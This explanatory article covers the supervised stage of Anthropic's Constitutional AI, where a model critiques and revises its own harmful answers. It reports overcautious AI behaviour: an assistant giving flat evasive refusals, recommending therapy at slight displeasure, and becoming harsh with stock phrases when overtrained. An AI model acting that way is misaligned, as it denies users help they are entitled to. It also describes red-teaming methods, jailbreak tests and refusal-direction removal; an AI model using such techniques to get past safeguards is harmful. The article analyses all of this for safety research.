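# The supervised stage of Constitutional AI: fine-tuning a model on its own critiqued and revised answers

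## Why Constitutional AI begins with a supervised stage

Constitutional AI is a method for training an AI assistant to avoid harm, in which a short list of written principles, the constitution, replaces human judgements about which answers are harmful. The AI company Anthropic published the method in December 2022 in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes two stages of training. In the supervised stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and the researchers train a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, an AI model supplies the judgements of harm. SL-CAI is the name for both the supervised stage and the model it produces, and RL-CAI is the final model. Anthropic still trains its models towards a written constitution, and its *Transparency Hub* lists this as a training aim for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released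 in September 2026.

Constitutional AI starts with rewritten answers partly because of how developers turn a language model into an assistant, and partly because of a fault in the assistant that Anthropic had trained earlier in 2022.

### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained language model has learned only to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further as an assistant, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

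Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the text-prediction training on them. The training error normally counts only the words of the answer (Lambert, *Lecture 2*), so the model learns to respond to users' questions rather than write them. Each example gives the model one answer to imitate but doesn't show which other answers would have been worse.

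Comparisons do carry that information. A preference model, also known as a reward model, is a language model adapted to give any answer a single score. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and training pushes the score of the chosen answer above the score of the other. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

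Equal scores give one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a preference model's score as a reward. The model writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Anthropic trained its April 2022 assistant this way, using about 137,000 prompts from its human data and 369,000 written by a language model (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced an alternative, DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning.

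To train a model to avoid harm, developers need red-team prompts, which are written to draw harmful answers from a model. Anthropic hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write such prompts in conversation with its models, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) made 38,961 of these attacks public. A helpful-only model tends to comply with these prompts because it has been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Developers still make helpful-only models for testing, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the term for versions without safeguards and harmlessness training.

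### The evasive assistant of April 2022

The April assistant learned from two sets of human comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. They picked the more helpful and honest answer in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in red-team conversations, which then continued from that answer. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm, and later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harm. In a sample that Bai and colleagues checked, crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

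It was hard to get harmful answers from models trained on both sets, but the models were often unhelpful. Many early ones gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The assistant also evaded questions with refusals like "I can't answer that", without giving a reason. In December, Bai and colleagues added that after a single objectionable request, the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

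Both papers trace the fault to the human labels. According to the April paper, a flat refusal is probably enough to earn a very good score on a red-team prompt, and a model only has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, which is easier than learning to be helpful. A better reply would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator", but their data could hardly have produced one. Workers always continued from the more harmful answer, so conversations got worse as they went on. After the first turn, the comparisons showed what to avoid but contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

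The December paper puts more weight on the instructions. It describes workers choosing the more harmless answer, and mentions the April practice of choosing the more harmful one as a possible further cause. The two descriptions differ slightly, but under either one, workers would rarely judge a flat refusal to be the more harmful answer, because it contains nothing harmful, and nobody had told them to value an explanation. This is the developers' own diagnosis, which they hedge with "likely" and "we think". Their partial fix in April was to include more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning, which left the harm labels unchanged.

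In April, Bai and colleagues planned to fix this by collecting the harm labels again with better instructions. The December paper instead does without human harm labels, for four reasons. Its researchers wanted to learn how AI systems can help supervise other AI systems, since human supervision may fall short as models approach or pass human ability. They wanted an assistant that is harmless without being evasive. They wanted the aims of training to be easy to understand, and a page of principles is easier to read than the tens of thousands of labels that RLHF typically uses, which no one can read through and summarize. They also wanted to be able to change the aims without commissioning new labels each time. Avoiding new human labels now saves a lot of money, since Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more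 and an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

Bai and colleagues also warn that automating supervision can obscure how decisions are made and makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

### The two stages and the remaining human input

In the supervised stage, a helpful-only model answers red-team prompts, usually in a harmful way, and then critiques and revises each answer under principles drawn at random from the constitution. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

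In the reinforcement learning stage, the model from the supervised stage, SL-CAI, writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model, prompted with a principle, judges which answer is better. These AI judgements of harm are combined with human judgements of helpfulness, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF. One preference model is trained on the combined data, and reinforcement learning against that preference model turns SL-CAI into RL-CAI.

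The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the "only human oversight". That holds for harm, where no human labels enter the training. Across the method as a whole, people still supply a good deal:

- **Principles.** The researchers wrote sixteen for the critiques and revisions and sixteen for the AI comparisons, in what they call an ad hoc way.
- **Few-shot examples.** These are pre-written critiques, revisions and comparisons, placed ahead of a request to show the model the format.
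- **Prompts.** People wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts and all 135,296 of the helpfulness prompts. A pretrained model generated another 140,335 red-team prompts.
- **Helpfulness labels.** The preference model of the second stage learns from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the helpful-only model is itself a product of RLHF on such labels.

The supervised stage depends on human helpfulness labels. The model can critique and revise its answers on request only because it follows instructions, an ability it acquired from human feedback. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and expect that extensive prompting of a pretrained model could remove it, but they leave the attempt to future work.

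### What the supervised stage is for

The supervised stage prepares the model for reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning could in principle start straight away if an AI model can judge which answers are less harmful. Bai and colleagues use the supervised stage to shift the model's answers easily and flexibly, and so "to reduce the need for exploration and the total length of training" in the second stage. They state this reduction as an aim, not as a measured result.

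Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, the search for answers that earn a high reward, because it has no example answers to copy. It can only make the answers a model already produces more or less likely, so an answer that never appears is never reinforced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked a thousand times for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. It gives instructions 990 times, refuses flatly nine times, and declines with an explanation once. Even if the explained refusal earns the highest reward, there is only one example of it to reinforce. The flat refusals are nine times as common and also score better than the instructions, so early training could easily settle on them and produce the evasive assistant again. If the model is first fine-tuned on explained refusals until it gives them 300 times in a thousand, there are many examples to reinforce from the first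 step.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, put this intuition into mathematics. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the best model that training could reach. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

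$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Informally, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of answers one must draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. If the best model would explain its refusal 90% of the time, the ratio for that kind of answer in the wifi example falls from 900 before fine-tuning to 3 afterward. Foster and colleagues prove that, in their framework, any algorithm needs computation at least on the order of the smaller of $C_{\text{cov}}$ and $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A better algorithm can reduce the number of reward labels needed, but not the computation below this bound. The proof concerns a simplified class of models, so it supports the logic of Anthropic's choice but does not estimate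 how much the supervised stage saved.

Experiments on other tasks show mixed benefits from a supervised start, or "cold start". In *Cell-o1* (2025), which trains language models to solve puzzles about single biological cells, reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model stalled. The model made formatting errors and assigned wrong labels, and its rewards were zero or negative. Training progressed once the model had been fine-tuned on worked solutions. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning could "hardly converge" without supervised fine-tuning first. About half of the systems covered in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, skip the step for simplicity. The others report steadier and faster training, and in one direct comparison the cold-started model also scored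 much higher at the end. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found about the same final accuracy with or without a cold start, but training sometimes collapsed into garbled output without one and never did with one.

A supervised start is therefore easier to justify by stability and speed than by final quality, and Anthropic wanted speed. The comparison with harmlessness training is loose, however, because these later tasks demand strict output formats and correct answers, and a pretrained model can fail at them completely. Anthropic already knew that reinforcement learning on dialogue could work without a supervised start, because the RLHF models that Bai and colleagues trained for comparison went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

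### Precursors

The idea of improving a model through written criticism predates Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues credit three earlier works whose methods they call "very similar" to the supervised stage.

The oldest of these studies, *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), tested whether a plain sentence of ethical advice would stop a question-answering model from choosing between two people on the basis of a stereotype. The advice made almost no difference. Training on examples about religion helped somewhat with ethnicity and hardly at all with gender.

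A year later, larger models could make use of such comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote feedback on 100 model-written summaries. The model generated twenty rewrites of each, and the researchers used an automatic measure to pick the rewrite closest to the feedback, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the picks. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, against 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did much better than smaller ones on a test that asked for the removal of particular offensive words from a sentence. It succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%.

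In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had the model write the criticism as well. They fine-tuned models on human-written critiques and rewrites of summaries. The large models could then use their own critiques to improve their own summaries, while small ones showed no improvement. Even for large models, rewriting with critiques worked better than rewriting without them only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the one the model rated most helpful.

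Constitutional AI replaced both the human-written feedback on individual answers and the special training in writing critiques with a general instruction-following model, a written principle and a handful of examples. Anthropic also applied the technique to answers to harmful requests instead of summaries, and used the model trained on the revisions as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

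## How the model critiques and revises its answers

The helpful-only model produces the training examples for SL-CAI in a fixed loop, with four rounds of critique and revision for each red-team prompt.

Bai and colleagues illustrate one round of critique and revision with a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an invented app. The researchers then append a pre-written request to identify anything in the answer that is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and the model replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second pre-written request tells the model to rewrite the answer without any such content. In the revision, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble. The researchers then remove the first answer, the critique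 and both requests, and place the revision directly after the original prompt. The result reads like an exchange in which the assistant declined from the start and explained why.

This new pair has the same form as the original prompt and answer, so the loop can run on it again. Bai and colleagues describe the procedure only in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let $x$ be the prompt, which may be a conversation of several turns, and let $\pi_H$ be the helpful-only model. Each principle is a pair of requests, $q_i$ for the critique and $r_i$ for the revision, and $E$ stands for a fixed set of worked examples that the model sees first. Then

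$$y_0 \sim \pi_H(\cdot \mid x)$$

and, for each round $i = 1, \dots, 4$, after a random draw of the pair $(q_i, r_i)$ from the sixteen principles,

$$c_i \sim \pi_H(\cdot \mid E, x, y_{i-1}, q_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_H(\cdot \mid E, x, y_{i-1}, q_i, c_i, r_i).$$

Here $y_0$ is the original answer, $c_i$ a critique and $y_i$ a revision. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the text. It samples at temperature 1, which means it picks each word with the probability it assigns to that word, so two runs on the same prompt will usually differ. For each prompt, the model generates nine texts: one answer, four critiques and four revisions.

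Each revision depends on the answer just before it but not on earlier answers or critiques, so the model has no record of why it made a change two rounds ago. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives the condition for a successful revision as, in effect, $R(y_i) > R(y_{i-1})$, where $R$ measures how well an answer fits the constitution. The 2022 loop does not check this condition, since it has no step that compares the new answer with the old one and keeps the better.

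### The sixteen principles and the worked examples

The principles overlap heavily. Most concern harm in general, in slightly different words. Others are narrower. One concerns help with crime, one gender bias, and one whether the answer suits young children. Another is about whether the answer sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist would write.

Some revision requests instruct the model to remove harmful content and also to politely point out harmful assumptions in the user's question or move the conversation in a positive direction. This probably helps explain why Bai and colleagues found that the revisions were rarely evasive. If the model only deleted the harmful parts of its answer to a harmful question, there might be little left but a refusal.

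The critique requests are often leading. Four of the sixteen ask for the model's strongest argument against its own answer, and several more ask it to identify how the answer is harmful, which presupposes that it is. A model trained to follow instructions will tend to find something to criticise even if nothing is wrong.

The model sometimes wrote a critique where the researchers wanted a revision, or a revision where they wanted a critique. The researchers addressed this by placing five worked examples, all formatted identically, before the request. Four concern harmful or prejudiced conversations, and the fifth, added for variety, corrects an overconfident explanation of general relativity. In two of the five, the critique approves the answer and the revision repeats it word for word, which shows the model that it can leave a good answer unchanged. One critique contains the statement that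 arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned".

### Four rounds on one prompt

Bai and colleagues show a full example of the critique and revision loop, using a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model's original answer gives practical tips.

In the first critique, the model writes that its answer gave advice on committing a crime and adds, less convincingly, that petty theft of cheap items can hurt low-income communities. In the first revision, it removes the tips, calls stealing unethical and illegal, and suggests assistance programmes or food banks for a person who has trouble affording groceries.

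The second critique describes this answer as "perfect". The model rewrites it anyway, changing a phrase or two and adding that the programmes can help with the cost of groceries.

In the third round, the model writes that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although the answer already does, and that it should discourage the user more strongly. The new revision includes a warning that theft harms both others and the thief, and ends with a plea to the user not to commit a crime.

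In the fourth critique, the model writes that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing in the question suggests that a child asked it. The printed example doesn't show which principles were used, but the wording strongly suggests that the randomly drawn principle was the one about children. The model then removes all mention of the law, including the point it had stressed in the previous round, and ends with general advice to be ethical and respectful.

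All four revisions are harmless, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first. The researchers observed the same pattern in their other samples, where the first revision often removed most of the harmful content and later ones made only minor improvements. It is doubtful that the fourth revision here is an improvement, since an adult reader would learn more from the first.

### What the ablations measured

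Bai and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or vary one part of a method to see how much it contributes. They varied the number of revisions and the number of principles, and tried leaving out the critique. Each time, they scored the revised texts with a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on human comparisons. The results therefore describe the training data for SL-CAI and don't directly measure a model trained on it.

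**Number of revisions.** Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions. Scores from a preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons fell, while scores from a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons rose. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable, because an assistant that no longer gives shoplifting tips is less helpful to users who ask for them.

Harmlessness scores rose steadily with each revision, although the researchers' impression was that later revisions changed little. One reason to be cautious about the rise is that preference models become less calibrated at high scores, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. When two answers both score well, the difference between their scores may poorly predict how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. Since the first revision removes most of the harm, the gains from the second, third and fourth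 probably fall largely in this less reliable range.

Some of the rise in scores may also come from answers becoming vaguer. The scores depend on human labels from a period when crowdworkers' choices favoured evasive answers, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their preference models for combined helpfulness and harmlessness learned to reward evasiveness. The pure harmlessness model probably learned to do the same, although nobody tested this.

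Comparing models trained on different numbers of revisions would have been a better test. The researchers trained such a series, SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4, where SL-CAI-$n$ learned from revisions up to and including the $n$-th. But the paper gives no separate scores for these four models, so it doesn't show whether the later revisions improved SL-CAI.

Later work on a similar loop suggests that extra rounds eventually stop helping. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to improve its own answer, without asking for a critique. Performance on multiple-choice questions about social bias peaked in the first round. When the model rewrote toxic text, the toxicity levelled off within about six rounds on average. The researchers also inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, and the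 model's internal representations moved towards toxicity at once, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds. Their model was given the whole conversation history, which Anthropic's was not, so the number of useful rounds may differ. But the sensitivity to the latest instruction fits the grocery example, where a principle about children undid part of the previous revision.

Using more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. This is not very surprising, since many of the sixteen principles are near-paraphrases of one another. Bai and colleagues kept the full set because they expected it to make the revisions more diverse, which would help exploration in reinforcement learning. They present greater diversity as a finding in the caption beneath the results, but write in the main text that they did not study it quantitatively.

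**Critique or direct revision.** The researchers also had the model revise its answer without writing a critique first. Revisions made after a critique generally scored as more harmless for small models, but only slightly more harmless for large ones. This is consistent with what Saunders and colleagues had found with summaries.

In samples from the 52-billion-parameter model, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions still tended to be less harmful than the original answers. A plausible explanation is that the revision request accounts for much of the improvement, because it already specifies what to remove. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning more transparent and help uncover subtler harms. The case for transparency is weaker than it sounds, because a critique is a useful record only if it explains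 the change that follows. In the grocery example, the model rewrote an answer immediately after calling it perfect.

### Where the loop breaks down

The loop relies on the model's ability to recognise harm in text it has just written. Some evidence supports this. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose later method *Reflect* also uses critique and revision, conclude that instruction-tuned models are better at noticing when an answer violates a principle than at writing a compliant answer in the first place. This advantage is more reliable in some models than in others.

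Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse by removing a single direction from their internal activations, so that any improvement would come from the critique and not from existing safety training. Each model then answered 90 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and critiqued and revised each answer once. The two models based on Llama improved much more than Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. One of the Llama models, which had been trained to reason step by step, produced no harmful revisions in several categories of harm.

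The revisions failed in two ways. Gemma and Qwen mostly missed the harm when critiquing their answers, and sometimes even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. The ordinary Llama model often identified the problem, but then added warnings to its answer and left the harmful content in place. The reasoning model failed in both ways.

Part of the gap between models may come from removing their refusals beforehand. This barely affected the Llama models on other tests, but Qwen's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. The altered Qwen almost always answered that a described action was not wrong, yet it could still classify harmful situations correctly in multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Tan infer that the model retained the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it in an open-ended critique. If so, a model's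 score on a multiple-choice safety test is a poor guide to how well it will critique its own answers.

A model that critiques competently can still fail if the principle drawn for the critique doesn't fit the answer. In a constructed example that opened an informal 2024 experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave advice on shoplifting, and the experimenter deliberately picked the principle about misogyny for the critique. The model followed its instructions. Its critique found no direct gender bias in the answer but offered a far-fetched reading in which there might be some, and its revision kept the shoplifting advice, leaving the answer about as harmful as before.

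Four rounds offer some protection against this. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, the misogyny principle is used in the first round for one prompt in 16, but in all four rounds for only one in 65,536. But Anthropic trained on the revisions from every round, so a bad first revision stays in the data even when a later one fixes it.

One remedy, tested in the same experiment, is to choose principles that fit the answer. The model labelled each answer with up to three problems, such as "illegal" or "racist", and principles that covered those problems became more likely to be chosen. Starting from 3,000 red-team prompts, the experimenter fine-tuned three models on revised answers. The revisions for the first model used random principles, those for the second used only matched principles, and those for the third used matched principles where the model had named a problem and random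 ones elsewhere. On a ten-point test of helpfulness, the three models scored 5.58, 5.35 and 5.74 respectively, all below the original model's 6.62. On ten harmful prompts, they avoided a harmful answer 9, 10 and 10 times. When the experimenter added a jailbreak, a text meant to make the model ignore its safety training, they avoided one 10, 5 and 9 times.

Matching principles therefore did no better than choosing them at random, but the test was too small to be conclusive. The model identified no problem in roughly 60% of its answers. The version that used only matched principles discarded these answers, which left about 1,200 training examples. The small training set alone could explain why this version was weak against the jailbreak.

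Bell and colleagues show the model the whole constitution instead of drawing one principle at random. The model rates its answer from 1 to 5 on every principle and revises it only if some rating is below 3. This saves computation and avoids spoiling good answers with needless changes, which the 2022 loop risks in every round. However, the check depends on how well the model judges its own answers. In a follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model makes a single decision to keep or revise its answer instead of giving ratings. When the researchers prompted five models to follow this procedure, the share of answers that the models chose to revise ranged from 21% to 99%.

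None of the 2022 ablations shows how many answers are still harmful after four rounds. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, measured this on newer models without training them. They took 1,000 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and ran four rounds of critique and revision with randomly drawn principles and the worked examples from 2022. They compared this with their own method, in which a classifier assigns each prompt to one of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination, and the model critiques and revises its answer once, using matching articles of the French penal code. The shares of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful were as follows.

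| Model | Original answer | Four rounds, random principles | One round, matched legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm in every column, but the order of the columns was the same. Four random rounds removed most of the harm, but GPT-5 still judged between about one in seven and three in ten answers harmful. The prompts were deliberately harder than older red-team prompts, which Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted in preliminary tests. These rates therefore can't be used to estimate how much harmful text remained in Anthropic's data.

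The legal method did better in less than half the time, at 44 seconds per prompt against 101 for Gemini. The matched articles may not be the only reason it did better, because Delage and colleagues also used a revision request that explicitly forbids content that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context", a common disguise for harmful requests, and asks for an empathetic tone. They also tested only prompts that fell under one of their five themes, so every prompt had a relevant article. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same revision request and include prompts that no article covers.

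## Fine-tuning on the revisions and the handover to reinforcement learning

SL-CAI learns from the red-team prompts and their revisions alone, without the original answers, critiques or principles, so it gets no practice in critiquing its own answers. The helpful-only model needed a principle and usually a critique in its prompt before it wrote a careful refusal. SL-CAI is given only the user's request, so it has to learn to write that refusal on its first attempt.

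### The training set and the loss

Bai and colleagues had 182,831 human-written and generated red-team prompts, and four revisions for each gave 731,324 examples. They also sampled two answers from the helpful-only model for each of the 135,296 helpfulness prompts, which added 270,592 examples. Revisions therefore made up about 73% of the roughly one million examples.

The paper describes the training in words. Written out, the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning on this data is

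$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in R}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{x \in H}\sum_{j=1}^{2} \log p_\theta(h_j \mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the set of red-team prompts and $H$ is the set of helpfulness prompts. For a prompt $x$, $y_i$ is the $i$-th revision and $h_j$ is one of the two helpful answers. The model with parameters $\theta$ gives an answer the probability $p_\theta$, the product of each word's probability given the prompt and the words before it. Training lowers the loss by making the example answers more probable.

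Both sums have the same form, so the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness depends only on the number and length of each kind of example. Revisions make up 73% of the examples, but their share of the words would be smaller if the helpful answers were longer than the revisions.

The model went through the data once, with a constant learning rate half that of pretraining and batches of 1,024 sequences. If each example filled one sequence, the stage took just under 980 updates.

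### Which model the researchers fine-tuned

According to their method section, Bai and colleagues made SL-CAI by fine-tuning a pretrained model, and used the helpful-only model only to generate the data. In the abstract, they call the method "self-improvement" and write that they "finetune the original model on revised responses", which makes it easy to assume that SL-CAI is the helpful-only model after further training.

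The paper is also inconsistent about which revisions the researchers used. The introduction mentions the "final revised responses", but according to the method section the training set contains the revisions from every round. If the set contained only the last revision for each prompt, revisions would make up about 40% of the examples instead of 73%.

SL-CAI starts from a pretrained model that has never been trained as an assistant, so the helpfulness examples have to teach it to hold a conversation and follow instructions, not just preserve those abilities. It learns them by copying the helpful-only model's answers. However, a pretrained model also has no trained habit of complying with harmful requests for the revisions to undo.

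### The relation to context distillation

Training a model to behave as if it had read a text that is no longer there was not new in 2022. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this context distillation. They had a prompt of 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Placed ahead of a user's message, it made a pretrained model act like that assistant, but it took up space and computing power every time. They therefore trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt, using the loss

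$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $X$ text from a large corpus. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match.

Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have had a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in a model's context, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model assign a higher probability to such lists, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of its next text.

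The supervised stage of Constitutional AI can be seen as a version of context distillation. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a revision of prompt $x$, taken at random from the four rounds, is $y$. The average loss on revisions of that prompt is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the revisions are, and training SL-CAI can't change it. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the same kind of divergence that Askell and colleagues minimised in 2021. They distilled one fixed prompt, which contained no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. In Constitutional AI the context is different for every training example, since it includes a randomly drawn principle and a critique of one particular answer. The model given the context is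 also different from the model trained to answer without it.

Distillation can lose some of a prompt's effect. In the 2021 tests, workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss. This may be partly because the student learns only from text it did not write. After deployment it continues its own sentences, and an early mistake may put it in a situation the training examples never covered.

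Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this by having the student write the answers during training. A teacher that can see the context supplies probabilities for each word, and the student learns to match them more closely. In one test, they distilled a prompt for classifying unsafe text. Llama 3.1 8B was right 70.7% of the time without the prompt and 75.3% with it. The older distillation method raised this to 77.2%, and the new one to 79.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods scored almost the same.

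SL-CAI has the older method's weakness, but in the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model does learn from its own answers. The older loss may even suit a first stage, because it heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to an answer that the teacher sometimes gives. The student therefore tends to cover the whole range of revisions, which is useful if the next stage depends on exploration.

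### How SL-CAI compared with other models

Bai and colleagues compared their models using Elo scores, a rating system from chess. A crowdworker holds a conversation in which two models each offer an answer at every turn, and picks the better one. The researchers then fit a score $E$ to each model so that the differences between scores match how often each model wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

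A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The Elo formula is the preference-model formula in different units, with one point of preference score equal to about 174 Elo points. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

The workers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models. SL-CAI was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model it started from. It was more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than a model trained by RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either of those two models. RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than all of these models.

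The most telling comparison is with the RLHF model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues told the workers in these tests to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were harmless. This should have favoured SL-CAI, which had learned from explained refusals, over a model trained on human labels that rewarded evasion. SL-CAI still came out as more harmful, so imitating good refusals evidently didn't make the model give them reliably enough.

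Reinforcement learning also reduced harm beyond the supervised stage on a separate measure. The researchers trained a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful a human attacker would judge an attack to be, and used it to score answers to 64 hand-picked prompts. The predicted harm fell progressively during training from SL-CAI to RL-CAI. Bai and colleagues caution that the scale may be poorly calibrated, because different workers may grade differently.

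### Two jobs in the second stage

SL-CAI first writes the answers that the AI judge compares, one pair for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. If the helpful-only model wrote them, many pairs would consist of two harmful answers, and the preference model could learn only which was less bad. Anthropic's April 2022 data had much the same weakness. When SL-CAI writes the pairs, more of them should consist of two refusals, so the preference model can learn what makes one refusal better than another.

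SL-CAI generates the answers used to train the preference model, and it is also the starting point for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected that using the same model for both would give better results, because the preference model would then score answers like those it was trained on. They expected the answers to be similar at least early in reinforcement learning, before the model had changed much.

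When the researchers trained RL-CAI for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases to most of its answers to red-team prompts, despite its good starting point. One such phrase was "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### The missing comparison

The RL-CAI and RLHF models differ in both their starting point and the source of their harm labels, because the RLHF runs began from a pretrained model instead of SL-CAI. Measuring the supervised stage's contribution would require running reinforcement learning with the same AI judgements but without SL-CAI. The paper argues that the stage reduces exploration and shortens training, but it reports no such run to test this.

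A remark in the paper suggests that a supervised start can matter little. The RLHF models of April 2022 had begun from a context-distilled model. In December the researchers dropped that step because they "didn't see much benefit" compared with the much larger improvement from reinforcement learning. Context distillation is only loosely comparable to fine-tuning on the revisions, though, because the distilled prompt contained no refusals and the revisions consist largely of them.

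Anthropic later left out the supervised stage in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). To compare three preference models cleanly, the researchers started all three reinforcement learning runs from the same helpful-only model, which had 175 billion parameters and was partway through its training. One preference model used the 2022 principles. The other two used principles about what is best for humanity, one with human helpfulness comparisons added and one without.

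Predicted harm fell in all three runs, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback can work without SL-CAI. The run without helpfulness comparisons became somewhat evasive after about 250 steps, while its counterpart with them did not. The researchers think the missing helpfulness data was the main cause. This is evidence against the idea that a model must first imitate explained refusals to avoid evasion.

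It doesn't show that the supervised stage was useless in 2022. The 2023 model was more than three times as large and could already follow instructions when the runs began. None of the three runs started from SL-CAI, so they don't show whether a supervised stage would have sped up training or improved the result.

### Open replications

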